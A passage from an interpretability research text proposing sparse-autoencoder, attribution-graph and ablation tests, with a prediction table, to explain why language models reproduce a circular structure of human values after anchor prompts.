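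A sparse autoencoder with too few features may merge concepts that often occur together, as neighbouring values do. *Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, describes this problem. A feature that responds to both nature and tolerance could therefore be a product of the autoencoder rather than of the language model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues also argued in 2025 that these features are not canonical units of analysis, so a result should hold with autoencoders of several sizes. Still, the sparse-autoencoder method produced the most regular circle in the steering comparison, so the features can evidently capture how values relate.

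An attribution graph connects features across layers and estimates how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses such graphs. Here, the graph would run from the anchor's words about nature to the probability of a low rating for wealth. If the persona account is right, many paths should pass through a few features for kinds of people, and graphs for different items should share those features. If the model relies on separate associations, the paths should differ between items. If it relies on shared wording, items that repeat the anchor's words should have short paths through features for those words.

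Such graphs can be very large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used autoencoders for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 425,984 features in total. For a single example, between 10,700 and 31,100 of them had a nonzero contribution score. Researchers have to cut most of these to get a readable graph, which might remove many weak associations and make the few remaining persona features look more important than they are. The graphs also usually treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to the anchor. Researchers should therefore run the same ablation test on the features on the main paths as on any others.

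Gemma 2 would be a good family to start with, because public autoencoders exist for it and Gemma 2 9B is the one model without a clear wave. If the 9B model's graphs had the same central features as those of Gemma 2 27B, its irregular curve would probably come from the averaging over anchors.

### What each explanation predicts

The association and persona accounts predict similar results for most of these tests. The court-order version and the comparison of shares across values separate them best, so those two should use the most anchors and prompts. The table assumes that a tuned model has already produced a wave with the ordinary anchors.

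| Test | Shared wording and consistent answering | Associations in ordinary text | Memorised theory | Inferred kind of person | Links from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor shares no words with the items | Wave shrinks or disappears | Wave stays | Wave stays if the model recognises the value | Wave stays | Wave stays |
| Nature anchor contains "safe and secure" | Personal security rises | Little or no rise | No rise | No rise | No rise |
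| Anchor in Korean, items in English | No wave from literal matching | Wave, perhaps closer to Korean speakers' values | Same circle as in English | Wave, perhaps closer to Korean speakers' values | Wave, perhaps weaker if tuning was mostly in English |
| Two invented words, both defined | Same answers for both words | Different waves if associations depend on context | Different waves | Different waves | Different waves |
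| River clean-up, voluntary or by court order | Similar waves | Similar waves, unless associations depend on motive | Weaker wave for the court order if the model infers no value from it | Much weaker wave for the court order | Much weaker wave for the court order if role-play taught motives |
| Activations copied at the full stop | Little effect | Effect possible, shares may differ between values | Effect if the model has identified the value there | Clear effect, similar shares for all values | Clear effect in the tuned model |
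| Tuned activations copied into the base model | No wave beyond similar items | Wave | Wave | Wave | No wave |
| Direction for a neighbouring value removed | Values beyond the neighbour fall too, with all items in one prompt | Mainly the neighbour falls | Mainly the neighbour falls | Mainly the neighbour falls | Mainly the neighbour falls |
| Attention to earlier answers blocked | Far half of the curve flattens | Small drop in height | Small drop in height | Small drop in height | Small drop in height |
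| Features for Schwartz's theory removed | Little change | Little change | Wave disappears | Little change | Little change |
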